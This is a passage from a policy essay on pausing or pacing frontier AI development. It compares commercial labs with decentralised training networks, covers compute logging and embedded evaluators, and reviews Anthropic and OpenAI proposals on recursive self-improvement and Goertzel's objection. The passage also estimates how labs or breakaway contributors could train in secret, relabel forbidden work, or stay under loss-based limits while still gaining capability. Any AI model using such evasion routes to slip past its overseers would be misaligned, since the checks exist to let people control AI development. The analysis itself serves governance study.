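| Who must agree | Five companies, and probably their governments | Whoever controls the network's rules, and then most contributors |
| How others check | Computing logs, inspections, evaluators inside each lab | Anyone can see that the public run has stopped, but not what contributors' chips do next |
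| Who gains by cheating | A lab that trains in secret and takes the lead | Contributors who copy the project and continue without the rest |
| What a cheat risks | Fines, lawsuits, exposure by its own staff | Its stake, if it hasn't already withdrawn it |

The five labs would need a common definition of what to stop. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They would rather let labs continue safety research and serve customers, even though this gives a company more chances to relabel forbidden work as permitted. They would treat doubtful cases as forbidden.

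In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every hour of chip time and what it was used for. In their example of a slowdown, research to make models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. They warn that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

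Epoch AI estimates that a leading data centre can perform about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. A lab that secretly used even 6% of one such site for six months could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the threshold in the California and New York laws and about 600 times what Covenant-72B used. The lab would also have to keep its own staff quiet, so evaluators who can talk to employees might learn about computing that the logs don't record.

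The network has some advantages in carrying out a pause. It could change its software so that nobody earned tokens for six months, and anyone could check the change. A lab that cheated could keep nearly all its usual speed, but a single contributor who cheated would make almost no progress. If 200 of the 1,000 contributors kept working together, they would do in six months roughly what the whole network does in five weeks.

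But the 200 would be much harder to find and punish than a lab. If the weights were public, they could start from the latest version, and other people could join them. With a Protocol Model, their group would first need to include someone holding each slice of the model. A breakaway group is a serious danger only if the network is at the frontier, but Long's argument about racing requires it to be.

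The labs are far enough ahead for now that they might pause while the networks continued. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, networks would grow about 4.5-fold during a six-month pause, which would reduce the labs' lead in training computation from about 1,000-fold to roughly 220-fold. If the pause continued, the networks would catch up in about 2.3 years, provided they could keep finding chips. Labs could therefore safely agree to a short pause that left out open networks, but not to one lasting several years.

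### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Both companies mainly want to slow development rather than stop it. They are most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside every frontier lab with employee-like access, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek wider agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

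That November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law that would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic had sounded more open to a pause earlier that year, when it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

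Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial".

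It may look smaller beside the company's recent pace. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example by staying near the front pushes its rivals to go faster too.

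OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reported early signs of recursive self-improvement and called for a federal framework. CAISI, a government body, would have to evaluate the strongest models but couldn't "approve or block deployments", as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI later said that safety should come first if it couldn't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of its models' abilities, and it wants mandatory national rules.

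In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on their models' loss after pretraining. A lab would not go past a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. For instance, loss after pretraining doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab could presumably obey the limit and still make its model much more capable.

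A permissionless network would struggle to follow a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, because somebody has to hold the new model back. If the network published its weights, a contributor could use the model that same day to write better training code. Gauntlet would reward the resulting updates regardless of who or what wrote the code.

### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, who develops decentralised AI through the SingularityNET project, thinks both companies are trying to control something that will soon be uncontrollable. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* argues that a pause makes sense only if advanced AI needs large training runs that inspectors can find. His own system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve, and is designed to run on ordinary computers in many locations. If such a system reached human-level ability, inspectors would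 have no large site to watch.

He also doubts that poorer countries would agree to stop, because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes a country richer. He criticises OpenAI for proposing an evaluator that can't block a dangerous model.

Goertzel is optimistic that Hyperon will overtake the labs' models in important practical ways, but it hasn't yet. Today's frontier models still need large data centres, so international limits could work for now. If Goertzel is right, governments have more reason to agree on limits soon.

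Goertzel wants a shared network that improves faster than any copy of it, rather than a pause. Someone could take the code, but not the network's many cooperating agents or the knowledge they build together. Like Long's argument, this depends on the network attracting more resources than its rivals. But Goertzel is franker than Long about the risks. He concedes that a defector might need an advantage in only one field, such as synthetic biology, to cause a catastrophe, and that a government might rebuild enough of the network for itself. He also regards capture by the richest token-holders as an unsolved problem.

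### Could public records help to verify an agreement?

An open network could provide better evidence than a lab could that a declared training run had stayed within a limit. If the network published intermediate versions of its model, anyone could measure their loss on an agreed text and see when the model reached the limit. Outsiders could also estimate the computation used from the number of updates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public some comparable information, including how the company divides its computing power, but outsiders need the embedded evaluators to confirm it.

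Verifying a pause is harder because it requires showing that nobody is training anything. A network's public record would show that its own run had stopped, but contributors could have moved their chips to a private run. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what each had been doing.

If a lab had records proving that its chips spent most of the six months answering customers' questions, they would also show that it had little computing power left for secret training. Checks like TOPLOC, which confirm that a particular model produced an answer, might provide part of that proof. An open network could ask contributors to register their chips with an inspector, but that would exclude anyone who wanted to remain anonymous.
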